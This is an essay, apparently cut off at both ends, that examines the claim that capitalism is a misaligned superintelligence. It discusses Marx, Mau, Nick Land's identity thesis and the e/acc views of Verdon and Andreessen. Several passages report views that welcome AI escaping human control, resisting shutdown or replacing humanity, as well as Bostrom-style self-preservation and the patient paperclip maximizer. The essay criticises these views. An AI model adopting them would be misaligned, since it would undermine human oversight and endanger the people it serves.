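With nearly twice the capital, his rival can buy better machines, make the goods more cheaply and cut the price. If the owner who stood still spends £100 a year making goods that sell for £110, a price cut of a little over 9 per cent wipes out his profit, and a larger cut leaves him with less than he spent. Jacobin's *Under Capitalism, We’re All Dominated by the Invisible Threads of the Market* (2023) adds that the threat doesn't have to be real. Even a firm that doesn't know its competitors' costs has reason to look for a cheaper process, because one of them might be about to find it first.

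According to this argument, the owner's character hardly matters. A greedy owner reinvests because he wants to, and a generous one reinvests because the market drives out owners who don't. The process therefore pushes accumulation up even though nobody in it aims at the total, and this is enough to call capitalism an optimizer.

The pressure to reinvest is strongest in industries where size cuts costs, such as steel or microchips. A barber can go thirty years without expanding and not be undercut by a larger competitor. Marx himself says that the owner alone divides profit between reinvestment and his own consumption, and he calls the division "his deliberate act". He reports that in the early eighteenth century, a Manchester manufacturer who offered his guests a pint of foreign wine drew remarks from his neighbours. By the end of the century, luxury was common, and some display had become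 a business necessity because it helped owners get credit. Their spending grew along with their capital. So competition seems to set a minimum rate of reinvestment and leave owners free to decide whether to reinvest more.

The argument also implies that firms facing little competition feel little compulsion, which is a problem for critics who mainly target monopolies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and no one could make him stop when the company's virtual-reality division lost more than $45 billion between 2020 and 2023. A defender can reply that accumulation doesn't have to happen inside each firm. If a company pays out all its profit as dividends, it stops accumulating, but capital as a whole keeps accumulating if the shareholders invest the money in other companies. The claim is then about the whole system, where growth is easier to see and no single owner's will is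 as evident.

### A blind subject or none at all

Later Marxists disagree about how literally to take "subject". The historian Moishe Postone took it more seriously than most. Søren Mau's doctoral thesis, *Mute Compulsion* (2019), quotes him calling capital a historical subject in Hegel's sense, but a "blind" one, which refers back to itself without being conscious of itself. The philosopher Chris Arthur located the missing consciousness in capitalists. Stavros Tombazos went furthest, treating capital as a living organism with use-value as its body, value as its soul, and a will of its own.

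Mau rejects all of these. He thinks Marx used "automatic subject" for how capital looks on the surface, where money seems to produce more money and the workers are out of sight, and he points out that Marx removed the word "subject" from this chapter in the French edition. He also has two arguments that don't depend on what Marx meant. First, Hegel's subject can step back from any particular aim, even staying alive, but capital can only expand value, and if it stops it is no longer capital. Second, capital consists of what people do, and commodities can't get to market without them.

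The first of these arguments counts against calling capital a subject in Hegel's sense, but not against comparing it to a paperclip maximizer, which also cannot step back from its goal. By denying that capital is free, Mau makes it look more like the machine that AI safety researchers fear, though he would resist the comparison if it implied a mind. He prefers to call capital an emergent property, a feature that a whole has because of how its parts are organized and that none of the parts has alone. Such a property can have effects of its own without consciousness or intention.

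*The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (Mau 2021) takes its title from Marx and uses the phrase for the power that capital exerts through people's surroundings, as distinct from violence and persuasion, which act on people directly. Workers who own no land or machinery can leave any particular employer, but they still have to work for one. Owners are subject to this power too, because they have to respond to the prices their rivals set.

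Mau also describes how the system recovers from failures. When firms expand quickly, they compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages cut into profits, expansion slows, unemployment grows and wages fall, until expansion is profitable again. In a crisis some firms go bankrupt, and the survivors buy their equipment cheaply and return to profit. Marx at first expected crises to bring capitalism down, but when the crash of 1857 did not, he came to see them as part of how it keeps going. The result resembles the self-preservation of Bostrom's AI, but Mau writes that "no one is in control", and nothing in the system has to understand why survival is useful.

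This is overstated for recent crises. In 2008 governments and central banks decided which banks to rescue, and Mau himself says that capitalism needs a state to guarantee property and money. His mechanism explains why wages and profits recover in a slump, but he doesn't measure how much of any actual recovery it explains.

### Writers who bring in AI

Left-wing writers who discuss both capital and AI compare them for different purposes, and few say that capital is literally intelligent.

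*Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) is mainly about what AI does for capital. Its title echoes a line in Marx's early manuscripts about an inhuman power that rules over everyone, including the capitalist. The book treats machine learning as a new kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated, because it approaches human perception and reasoning in narrow domains. The third chapter, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", considers a machine with general intelligence. Marxists have usually held that only human workers create surplus-value, but the book argues that such a machine could in principle do so too, which would mean that M–C–M′ could continue with no people in it. According to the blurb on AbeBooks, humanity will become obsolete, or else a species of transhumans "working for a wage until the heat death of the universe", unless there is a communist revolution.

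*Inhuman Power* argues that capital does not need human beings as such, and that AI might let it act on this. This does not require capital to be intelligent. Land also starts from Marx's idea of self-expanding capital, but he welcomes where it leads.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli comes closer to calling capital intelligent, but he means that it accumulates human intelligence. In a 2016 e-flux article, he calls capitalism a process of "encephalization", a term from evolutionary biology for the growth of the brain relative to the body. In his account, the process began in the factory, where Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, to absorb and automate the division of mental labour. It continues in data centres that collect what people know and do. He adds that the word "capital" comes from the Latin for "head".

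In Pasquinelli's account, the intelligence belongs to people, and the machines collect it. He dismisses the idea of an AI that wakes up and pursues its own ends as animism for the rich, and says that to believe in the autonomy of AI is "to support the autonomy of capital against the autonomy of society". He would therefore reject the claim that an alien superintelligence already exists, since he thinks talk of alien minds hides both the workers whose knowledge the machines use and the companies that own the machines. His evidence is mostly historical. It shows that people have often mistaken hidden labour for machine intelligence, but not that a machine can never act in ways its owners didn't choose. He says AI will never be autonomous because it is a component of planning, marketing and finance, but a component can still behave in unintended ways, and one that many companies depend on is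 hard to remove.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in "Can Humanity Survive AI?", the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue, that AI might cause human extinction and that the left was wrong to ignore the possibility. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post introducing the story, he wrote that superintelligent systems that don't put humanity first may already exist, and he described such systems as agents that pursue a reward at the expense of everything else. But he is not reassured when left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He thinks the two dangers make each other worse, because the companies building AI are under pressure to make it more capable and autonomous, and a system that earns enough money will be about as hard to shut down as the New York Stock Exchange. His later book, *Obsolete*, offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically.

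Lovely summed up the conflict as capitalism against humanity, which is too simple. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, and it built nuclear and biological weapons and ran the reactor at Chernobyl. Rivalry between states can also drive the development of dangerous technology. Capitalism adds many private investors who expect to profit from building AI and who won't bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

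### The economy as a superorganism

Nate Hagens, who left finance to work on energy and ecology, reaches a similar view without drawing on Marx. In *Economics for the Future* (2020), published in *Ecological Economics*, he describes the world economy as a "superorganism", biologists' term for a colony of insects that behaves like a single animal. He argues that people seek the feelings that rewarded their successful ancestors. Where resources are plentiful, they cooperate in companies and nations to maximize financial surplus. This requires energy, which comes mostly from burning carbon. The result is an energy-hungry system that no one designed and that he calls mindless.

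Hagens emphasises energy because it replaces so much human work. He estimates that a barrel of oil contains about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy and that a labourer produces about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, so a barrel is worth more than 11 years of labour. He lowers this to about four and a half years because people turn energy into useful work more efficiently. People in an economy used to such cheap energy will resist giving it up.

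Hagens blames evolved human desires, while Marx blames ownership and competition, so they disagree about what would change if capitalism ended. On Hagens's account, a socialist economy with the same desires and the same oil supply could also become a superorganism.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on global risks who has often appeared on Hagens's podcast, said in conversations in 2023 that the global economy is already a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that it runs on billions of human minds and coordinates them through prices and profit, which give little weight to the health of forests and oceans. AI worries him largely because it would speed up this system. His claim requires the economy to have greater general ability than humans, whereas Hagens's mindless organism only has to be large and consume a lot. The participation of billions of intelligent people doesn't establish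 that ability, because a crowd can be less intelligent than its members.

### Who disappears when capital acts

Some of the sharpest criticism of treating capital as a subject comes from the left. Marx used the word "fetishism" for the habit of treating relations between people as properties of things, much as worshippers treat a god they have invented as an independent being. Someone who says that capital wants cheaper labour may be doing the same. Particular people run the companies that seek cheaper labour, vote for the dividend and lobby against the minimum wage. A theory in which capital makes the decisions supports a chief executive's claim that the market left no choice but to close a factory.

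Mau makes a similar complaint about Postone and others who read Marx as a theorist of impersonal domination. He argues that they tend to play down class and treat capitalists' power over workers as a side effect of value's power over everybody. But value could not have this power unless most people had to sell their labour to those who own the means of production.

The essay *Mind Control Without Controller* extends the charge of fetishism to AI, arguing that AI systems, like commodities, look like independent things because the people who deal with them cannot see the social processes that produce them. It also claims that in digital capitalism the laws of value "quite literally program the algorithms". But programmers write the algorithms on their employers' instructions, and a critic of fetishism should say so.

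The reply is that the owners are not free either. Jacobin's review insists that capital isn't a cabal and that the market dominates bosses as well as workers. If this is right, blaming greedy individuals is also a mistake, because kinder ones would face the same prices. Worker-owned cooperatives are a useful test, since they have no separate class of capitalists. Fagor, a Basque appliance maker owned by its workers, still went bankrupt in 2013 after Spain's housing crash and competition from cheaper producers. But Fagor belonged to Mondragon, a federation of cooperatives, which found places for many of its workers in other member firms. Although market pressure made the factory fail, the worker-owners had some say in who would pay for it.

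## Nick Land's case that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks the people behind capital's actions matter less than some left critics suppose, and that they will matter even less in the future. These critics worry that describing capital as acting by itself hides those people. In March 2014 Land told a conference that a single question had guided all his interests for twenty years. That question is the title of the transcript, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

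"Teleological" refers to the end towards which something develops. Land holds that capitalism and AI are heading for the same endpoint and are therefore one development, which economists and computer scientists describe in different vocabularies. His claim goes further than the undisputed point that companies use AI, or the comparisons Stross and Chiang made between corporations and AIs.

Land's evidence in 2014 was that people who write about markets and people who write about machines keep arriving at the idea of order that nobody directs. He mentioned Kevin Kelly, whose book *Out of Control* drew explicit analogies between market economies and computing, and roboticists who got complicated behaviour by combining very simple parts. He also noticed that some people who used to build AI had begun to assume that it would arrive and to ask what could protect the public from it, much as others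 seek protection from markets.

This is weak evidence that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process. The same equations describe sound in air and ripples in a pond, which are different phenomena. Land ended by asking his audience whether anyone could usefully separate capitalism from artificial intelligence. He gives his reasons for answering no in other writings and interviews.

### The argument in steps

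Land seldom lays out his reasoning in order, but it amounts to this:

1. Capitalism runs on positive feedback, so its growth causes more growth.
2. Markets process information that no single participant has, with no mind in charge.
3. A process that handles information, rebuilds itself to handle more and escapes whatever restrains it is intelligent, whatever it consists of.
4. Such a process leads to an artificial superintelligence, and this endpoint explains what capitalism was from the beginning.

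In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land contrasts positive feedback with the negative feedback of a thermostat, which keeps a room's temperature steady by turning the heating off when the room gets too warm and on when it cools. In positive feedback, a change amplifies itself. Land thinks commerce and industry stimulate each other in this way. Cheaper cloth, for example, attracts more buyers, whose money pays for better looms, which make cloth cheaper still. He concludes that capitalism "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is only its "temporary host".

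This is close to Marx's M–C–M′, but Land leaves out the workers. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he told the Australian philosopher Vincent Lê that Marx had followed the labour theory of value so far that he exposed it as inconsistent. Land sides with the Austrian school, which traces value to what buyers want instead of to labour. Marxists who accuse him of hiding the source of the surplus are therefore assuming a theory he rejects.

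The idea that markets process information comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices pass on knowledge scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers on other continents use less of it without having heard of the mine. Land told Lê that Hayek had the best instincts about unplanned order. But Lê pointed out that Ludwig von Mises, whose system Land admires more, repeatedly denied that the market is an autonomous machine and traced everything in it to the decisions of individuals. If Mises is right, the intelligence belongs to the buyers and sellers, and prices only pass information between them.

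Land's idea of intelligence also emphasizes skill at reasoning less than Bostrom's does, and autonomy more, meaning how far a process keeps going under its own power when people try to contain it. He tells the history of capitalism as a series of escapes from containment. In Land's account, it started in northern Italy because the city states couldn't agree on anything, so military engineers could go from one to another selling ideas that gave the buyer an advantage. He says China was "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" until a century of foreign humiliation left it unable to.

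A commenter on Lê's *Capitalism as Singularity* asked why anyone should call such a process intelligent, arguing that making mistakes and recording what works is not so different from natural selection, which needs no mind. Escaping doesn't prove intelligence either, since fires and viruses escape too. Land could give a better answer, that capitalism, unlike a fire, funds research into better ways of doing research. But people carry out that research, so this answer shows that capitalism contains a lot of intelligence, but not that it has any of its own.

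In his essay "Machinic Desire" (1993), quoted in Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land described what looks like the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. This is the plot of the *Terminator* films, which he often cited.

Land's claim has a sober interpretation. Investors pay today for what they expect tomorrow, so if enough of them believe that thinking machines are coming, they will fund the chips and laboratories that could produce them. Land coined the word "hyperstition" for fictions that make themselves real. In these cases, though, the cause is a belief people hold now, not the future itself, and that belief can be mistaken, as investors in internet companies found out in 2000.

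Land means something stronger. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, asked him about the "lemurs" in his group's writings of the 1990s, entities that haunt the minds of the living. Land denied that they were metaphors and said that "time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea. Neither physics nor economics gives any reason to believe in such AIs. A reader can reject them and keep the rest of the argument, but then superintelligence is only a possible outcome of capitalism and doesn't explain how capitalism began.

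### From "Machinic Desire" to the conversations with Lê

Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, follows the theme from Land's 1988 essay on Kant and capital to his 2018 publication on Bitcoin and finds no fundamental break, though Land's attitude changed. The 1988 essay was hostile to capital and encouraged a feminist uprising against it. In the early 1990s, while teaching at the University of Warwick, Land drew more heavily on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) had suggested going further "in the movement of the market". Tuomas thinks he read them selectively. They hoped that groups of people would free themselves from capital, but Land wanted capital to be free of people. He dismissed their later warning that the process could do harm.

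"Teleoplexy" (2014) restates the thesis in drier language. Land coined the word for a process in which means and ends merge, so that what began as a tool becomes the purpose. He looked to prices for a measure of the process, because investors who value a company are estimating its capacity to grow. By 2018, when Justin Murphy interviewed him for the podcast Other Life, Land was writing a book on the philosophy of Bitcoin. Bitcoin suits the thesis because software and competing machines maintain the currency without a central bank.

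Lê, who wrote a book on Land, gives the clearest statement of the thesis. He defines capitalism by two features. Means become ends, because competition makes producers reinvest most of their profits in better means of production, as Marx also argued. Competition also determines which means count as better, since cheaper methods win. Lê argues that anything with a goal has to find means and learn which of them work, so capitalism in this sense is a condition of any goal-directed intelligence. In his view, politics can speed capitalism up or slow it down but cannot escape it. He calls communism, fascism and social democracy "friendly AI" projects because each tries to restrain or abolish capitalism. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing".

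Land didn't accept all of this. He told Lê that libertarians had explained how capitalism ought to work, but societies ignored them and spent the proceeds on other projects. He thinks capital will be secure only when it can defend itself. Ordinary property exists by permission of a government. Land borrows the idea of "sovereign property" from the blogger Curtis Yarvin, meaning property that needs nobody's permission, as when a state is itself a corporation. Because capital mostly lacks this security, Land thinks capitalism is becoming a superintelligence but isn't one yet.

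Land hasn't settled whether capitalism is bound to win. In the same conversation he called it "in some sense deluded" to trust that capitalism must win because nothing else makes sense, and then said that capitalism has already taken the future and is flowing back to us. He compared the puzzle to one that troubled Calvinists, who believe that God has fixed the outcome and still have to decide what to do, and he admitted that they never solved it. Controlling AI would be difficult even if capitalism can fail, and impossible if it has already won.

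### Why "misaligned" is no complaint

Land rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The thesis supports people who call capitalism misaligned, since they usually assume that an equally capable system could have had a better goal. In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, Land started from what the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called basic AI drives. These are the all-purpose means of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and they include becoming more intelligent. Land argued that an advanced intelligence needs no other goals. In his view, a system that uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence will outcompete one that diverts some of it to making paperclips, so competition will eliminate the paperclip makers. He added that every final goal in nature began as a means to something else and outgrew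 that use.

Land still holds this view. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes him calling the drive to optimize intelligence "transcendental", Kant's word for what must hold for something to be possible. Lê makes a similar criticism of Bostrom, arguing that Bostrom sees that agents with different goals pursue the same means but doesn't conclude that the means are the real end.

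Bostrom has a good reason to stop there. A patient paperclip maximizer would know that rivals would overtake it if it started making paperclips now. It would put everything into growing, as Land's intelligence optimizer does, and make paperclips only when it had no rivals left. Competition can't weed out such a machine, because it behaves like Land's optimizer until it wins. Land's argument therefore predicts how minds will act while they compete, but not what they would do afterwards. He could reply that competition never ends, but his theory doesn't guarantee that. Evolution doesn't help him much either, because natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants and still produced people who use contraception.

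If Land were right, calling capitalism misaligned would make little sense. An objective is misaligned relative to some standard, and he recognizes no standard outside the process, which he thinks is using human beings and will outlast them. He told Sobchak that "the only agency that remains is alignment," meaning that people should listen to what is happening and cooperate with it, rather than that the process should be aligned with people.

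Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) disapprovingly quotes Lê, who presents accelerationism as a critique of human narcissism, the belief that the universe revolves around us. But people can object to human extinction without believing that. Parents, for example, may object because they want their children to live. Even if every advanced intelligence came to value only its own growth, people would have a reason to fear it and no obvious reason to side with it.

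### Speed, direction and definition

In *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, Srnicek and Williams (2013) share Land's enthusiasm for technology but want to use it against capitalism. They accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast within limits that never change, whereas real acceleration would include choosing where to go. They add that capitalism restores some old things while destroying others, as when Thatcher and Reagan combined deregulation with Victorian family values. Their complaint that nothing was developing except marginally better gadgets is now out of date, since technology companies have built systems that write software and hold conversations. But their point about direction still holds, because a process can work faster and faster towards a goal that nobody would choose.

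Land answered in 2017 that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial. He argued that anything that consistently feeds acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence", be capital, so he dismissed the idea that left accelerationism would gain serious momentum. The movement did fade, as Benjamin Noys, the critic who gave accelerationism its name, acknowledges in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025). But Land's reason for predicting this was unfalsifiable, because even if a planned economy had outpaced every market, he would have had to call it capital.

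The blog The Dangerous Maybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, puts the problem in Kant's terms. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition, so we can know it without observing any bachelors. Land states his thesis as though it were true in this way, but only experience could confirm it. The blog classifies the thesis as true by definition but knowable only through experience, a combination Kant thought impossible. On this view, when superintelligence arrives, people will see that the concept of capitalism already contained it. A commenter objected that Deleuze and Guattari didn't think of a tendency as a hidden identity that is later revealed, and that what emerges may change what capitalism is.

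Land doesn't need such an exotic category. He could claim that capitalism and AI are identical in the way that water and H₂O are. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, accept that water is necessarily H₂O, even though chemists needed experiments to discover it. But those experiments could have turned out differently, so Land would have to name a result that would prove him wrong.

Growth might supply one. A runaway process should speed up, yet the world economy grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s. Land can explain this, since he thinks governments divert output that would otherwise feed back into the process. He may be right, but if every slowdown is attributed to containment and every spurt to capitalism, no growth figure can count against his claim.

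Technology that governments built is harder for Land to explain. The United States government, not private investors, paid for the first atomic bombs and for the network that grew into the internet. Land could point to rivalry between states, which he already treats as the condition of capitalism's first escape. In that case, competition drives the technology, and the competitors don't have to be capitalists.

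His forecasts are easier to check. In 1995 he told *The Guardian* to expect a big upheaval in 1996, and his research group at Warwick later placed similar hopes in the Y2K computer problem. Neither caused much disruption. He did better in "Meltdown" (1994), where he favored neural networks, which learn from data, over AI that people design from the top down. He told *Compact* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a "triumphant liberal technology" because developers train them without knowing what goes on inside. He was right about the engineering, but a few rich companies decide when to train the largest models and how to sell them, so the decentralization he admires does not extend beyond the network itself.

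### Who is there to accelerate?

At a London conference in 2010, Ray Brassier, a former student of Land's who co-edited his collected writings, objected that Land urges people to intensify the process, but intensity is something living beings experience, and the process is supposed to leave them behind. He also warned that people who give up on strategy end up serving those who still have one, which in practice means ordinary business interests.

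Lê usually says that whether he is for or against the process is beside the point, and Land agreed with him. On these terms, accelerationism would be a description of events, with no recommendations. Yet Land keeps taking sides. He told Sobchak that demographic change alarms him because he likes liberalism, and The New World reports that he believes in "race realism", the view that ethnic groups differ in their average traits. Someone who regards humanity as a temporary host for the process has no obvious reason to care which humans host it. Lê says Land thinks certain populations, such as Protestant ones, are better at bringing about modern capitalism. That would give him a reason to care, but it would also mean that the process depends on its hosts far more than the identity thesis suggests.

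Brassier kept part of Land's philosophy. In a paper on the two men, Lê explains that both use death to deflate human self-importance, but that Brassier means the eventual end of the solar system, which no political process can control. Brassier's view lets one accept that the universe doesn't revolve around us without siding with the market, two positions that Land combines.

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani's account of reason leaves little room for calling capital intelligent. In "The Labour of the Inhuman" (2014), he treats being human as a commitment to give reasons and to keep revising what we take ourselves to be in light of them. He calls the result inhuman because it may look nothing like present-day people, but he defines this project against antihumanism, as *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* makes clear. By this standard, capital isn't a mind because it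 can't ask whether accumulation is worth pursuing.

Land's best counterevidence is the language model. He has remarked that these systems do stunningly well at the "squishy" things, such as sympathy, that people thought machines would never manage. They came largely out of a commercial race. Negarestani could answer that the models learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who were already giving one another reasons.

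Tuomas has a more practical doubt. Land's story has only one ending, and a climate crisis could interrupt capitalism before it produces a superintelligence.

### Land's return to attention

On 3 October 2025 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson released an interview with the writer Conrad Flynn (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Flynn called Land "huge in Silicon Valley" and claimed that people in the industry wanted to use AI to conjure demons. Nine days later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted a podcast episode that discussed Land, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025). The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already named Land a "patron saint". VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* reported on a San Francisco party in Land's honour, with Yarvin and the musician Grimes among the guests.

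Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the industry. He said Flynn had the direction of influence backwards, because the ideas come to us from the future. Flynn's story also contradicts the thesis he claims to expose, because he imagines a group of people steering AI towards a hidden purpose, whereas Land thinks nobody is steering it.

Interest in Land continued into 2026. Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026) described the launch of Lê's book *Unknown Lands* at a Baptist church in Melbourne. In September, Crónica's *El capitalismo... ¿cobró conciencia y usa la IA para “deshacerse” de la humanidad?* (2026) explained the identity thesis to Mexican newspaper readers. According to the article, Land inverts Marx's "general intellect", a society's shared knowledge, by turning it into the intelligence of capital itself.

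A columnist in Spike's *Nick Land November* granted that capital is a force beyond any individual's control but denied that the outcome is settled. The columnist argued that companies use talk of inevitability as cover for restructuring whole industries, and that weak policy and regulation let them do it. Land himself told Compact that he had gone back to the drawing board since Trump's return to office, because this wasn't the near future he had foreseen, and that he couldn't pretend there was any "prophetic vindication" in it.

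## How effective accelerationists turn the warning into an endorsement

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, takes its name from accelerationism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user calling himself Based Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the AI hardware company Extropic. He also published the movement's basic theory, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in 2022.

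In a public conversation with Marc Andreessen in March 2023, Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety (transcribed in diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). Seven months later, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) put Verdon's account at the top of its list of "patron saints", which also includes Land.

### What they accept from the critics

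Verdon builds on the physicist Jeremy England's argument that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of that energy. Verdon treats life, evolution and intelligence as successive refinements of this tendency. He places "meta-organisms" such as states and corporations, which compete for resources, above single organisms. He calls capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it directs resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization as a whole, and he notes that Land had emphasized the same idea.

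Verdon also concludes that accurate control of the economy is "practically impossible", because a regulator sees only part of it, reports lose detail on their way up a hierarchy, and any model simple enough for a person to understand leaves out too much.

Andreessen likewise calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", and cites Hayek to explain why no central planner could match it. He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology, which he says never stops spiralling upward. Noys observes that e/acc has taken the dystopian idea of corporations as sentient beings, familiar from William Gibson's science fiction, and turned it into a promise.

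So both men largely accept that the system pursues an objective with more than human ability. They disagree with the critics about whether that objective is wrong.

### Three claims that do different work

Their approval rests on three claims:

- **Alignment:** the process serves human wants, so it already has the right objective.
- **Growth:** a larger and smarter civilization is good in itself, whoever or whatever benefits.
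- **Futility:** nobody can stop the process, so one may as well help.

These claims don't support one another. Someone who accepts only the alignment claim should want to stop the process if it no longer served people, while someone who accepts the growth claim would let it continue. If the futility claim is true, neither opinion would change what happens.

Andreessen mostly argues that capitalism is aligned with human interests. He writes that the machine "serves us" because a sale happens only if buyer and seller both gain, and competition then lowers prices. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", which could mean only that growth pays for good things. But he also says that growth *is* progress, which rules out growth that makes people worse off.

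Verdon appeals more to growth. His *Notes* describe e/acc as following the "will of the universe" towards civilizations that extract ever more energy, and as having no particular allegiance to biological life. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he says some people want to build a god in the human image, while his own side is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

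The *Notes* shift from alignment to growth by changing the meaning of "utility". Verdon first uses the word for whatever helps an organism get resources. When he reaches capitalism, he writes "utility/energy", as if the two were the same. A civilization that captures more energy then has more utility by definition, and Verdon never asks who gains from it.

Verdon made all three claims in one answer to the physicist Stephen Hsu, who published the interview in July 2026. Hsu asked what use a mind running on silicon would be to us. Verdon replied that capitalism turns self-interest into "emergent altruism", which is the alignment claim. He then said that energy capture is a better measure of progress than human happiness. Finally, he said he was at peace with every possible future, including one with machines wholly independent of people, because "You don't actually have the power to stop progress".

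A critic in the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reported that e/acc's defenders, when told that a natural tendency isn't good merely because it is natural, stop defending the tendency and say that fighting the universe is pointless.

The futility claim fits badly with other things both men say. Andreessen wants "conscious and deliberate" effort to keep the spiral going, which would be unnecessary if the spiral could never end. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the future being open. Verdon told Hsu that people who dwell on AI disasters make them more likely, so he thinks beliefs can change the outcome. He also fears that his opponents could create a world government that halts progress.

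He can defend the narrower claim that a country or company that slows down alone will fall behind those that don't. This is plausible, but it describes a coordination problem and leaves open whether competitors could or should agree to slow down together.

### Does a trend justify itself?

A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. What the doctor says about the nitrogen cycle may all be true, but it gives the woman no reason to refuse treatment. The same objection applies to the growth claim even if Verdon's physics is correct.

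Verdon has a better defence than appealing to the will of the universe. He told Hsu that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, but the capture of free energy (energy available to do work) is. He sees pain as a noisy signal that our persistence is in danger, so he thinks we should aim for persistence directly.

But a dying patient wants morphine even though it won't prolong her life, so pain matters to her apart from what it signals. A quantity also isn't worth increasing just because it can be measured. Physicists can measure mass precisely, but nobody thinks a heavier civilization is better. Verdon's two standards can also conflict. Bacteria have persisted for more than three billion years on tiny amounts of energy, while a civilization with abundant energy may use it to destroy itself.

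### What Land doesn't promise

Land makes the same or a similar claim about growth, but he doesn't tell people that they will enjoy the result. One of his early essays, quoted in Blaze Media's *Nick Land's breed of arcane futurists declare war on time*, describes a point at which "impending human extinction becomes accessible as a dance-floor". In *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, Lyddon traces this to Land's reading of Freud and the French writer Georges Bataille, which led Land to embrace self-annihilation.

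Andreessen took Land's phrase and reversed its meaning for humans. He writes that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is", and he hopes it will support 50 billion people or more. But if humanity is only a temporary host, as Land thinks, a period of prosperity is no evidence that the machine will keep supporting people. Andreessen's view depends on people continuing to benefit however capable the machines become, and Land's theory gives no reason to expect this.

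Verdon's position is between theirs. He calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence must move beyond biology to reach the stars, but he told Hsu that he hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" in which AI gives people longer and healthier lives. His followers are divided on the same question. A commenter in *What is up with e/acc* thought that most of them simply expect new technology to improve everyone's life, though others see AI as humanity's successor.

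In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another commenter objects to the accusation that Verdon would accept an AI that kills everyone, saying that Verdon doesn't expect this because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a reason to regret such an outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome less likely. The *Notes* do predict that conscious machines will outcompete unconscious ones, but even if this is right, conscious machines could still do without us.

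The same commenter thought the real dividing line was whether someone believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". Unlike the other two claims, this belief would give ordinary people a reason to welcome the process, and there is historical evidence for it.

### The argument from the record

If the critics are right, people have lived for two centuries with a superhuman optimizer that nobody controls, which is something like the experiment that people who fear AI expect to be fatal. In 1800 about four in ten children died before five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Average income has risen more than tenfold while the population has grown about eightfold. Andreessen adds that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

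A defender can also explain why this happened. Nobody had to write down human values for the market, because each buyer supplies their own by choosing what to pay for. A firm that makes things people don't want loses money and closes. When a firm invents something useful, most of the benefit goes to other people. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create.

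Deliberate attempts to do better have often done worse. Soviet planners claimed to serve the people directly, but drained much of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. A cautious observer in 1820 could have correctly pointed out that machines were ruining handloom weavers, that factories poisoned the air and that nobody was in charge, but stopping industry would still have been a terrible mistake.

On this view AI is the next stage of capitalism, so capitalism's record is the best evidence about what AI will do. Andreessen also calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The word "murder" is overheated, but if AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have helped to cure. The burden of proof would then fall on those who want to stop AI development.

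To answer this argument, anyone who calls capitalism a misaligned superintelligence has to explain why life under it has improved so much. Either capitalism is less misaligned or less capable than they say, or something else has held it in check.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that what held for markets in general will also hold for what comes next. Nordhaus's estimate covers American businesses in the second half of the twentieth century. Innovators kept so little of the value they created because rivals copied them and prices fell. A company with an AI lead that nobody could close might keep far more. The estimate also leaves out harm to bystanders.

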